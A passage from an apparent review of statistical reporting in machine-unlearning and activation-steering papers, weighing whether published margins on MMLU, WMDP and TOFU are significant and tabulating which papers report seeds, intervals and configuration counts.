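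The results for retention are less clear. MMLU accuracy was lower than the control's for eight of the ten directions, by as much as 4.3 points. But, as on Mistral, the control's MMLU accuracy varies between tables, from 52.7% to 56.4%, probably because the steering strength differed. Some of the accuracy apparently lost by using a meaningful direction could therefore be due to a difference in strength.

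The side effects are mostly too large for any of these errors to explain. Steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward refusal raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 3.8% to 100%, compared with 4.8% under the random control. The weakest case is school mathematics on Zephyr, where steering toward step-by-step reasoning scored 17.4% and the control scored 15.1%, with a margin of error of about ±2.8 points. Dang and colleagues describe the effect on that model as limited.

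### What the published figures can't settle

Three of these verdicts could change with data that the teams probably already have or could produce cheaply.

Per-question answers would settle the closest comparisons. ETW's 11-question lead over NPO on biology would be significant if there were fewer than about 30 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. That number can't be worked out from the published accuracies.

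Repeated runs would test the leads that hold only narrowly. UUE's lead over RMU on Phi-1.5 would no longer be statistically significant if each method's score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs, even without correcting for selection. That is a modest amount of variation, and neither method has a published estimate of its run-to-run variation on this model.

With the full list of configurations and their scores, readers could replace the guess of 27 with the actual number tried and see how similar the candidates were. They could also see whether a baseline's best setting lay at the edge of its grid.

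The next table shows which of these items three of the papers report. For each item, the last column names a 2026 paper, discussed earlier, that reports it.

| Item | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Koh and colleagues | A 2026 paper that reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with new seeds | No | No | No | Tang and Khanna, for one comparison |
| Intervals or standard deviations | No | No | No | Tang and Khanna, across three seeds |
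| Separate data for choosing settings | None described | None described | No, tuned on the reported TOFU scores | Ożóg and colleagues |
| Number of configurations | In part: layers and batch counts for RMU, full grids for baselines | No, only "grid search" | No, only the selected values | Shkabrii and colleagues |
| Trade-off curve | Scatter plot of the search | Plots of UUE's regularization strength on TOFU | Scatter plot on TOFU, none on WMDP | Shkabrii and colleagues |

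These papers are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common such gaps in reporting are. Their tables suit this kind of arithmetic because the test sizes are known and some of the margins are small. The last column shows that each item is feasible, although the papers listed there also have gaps.
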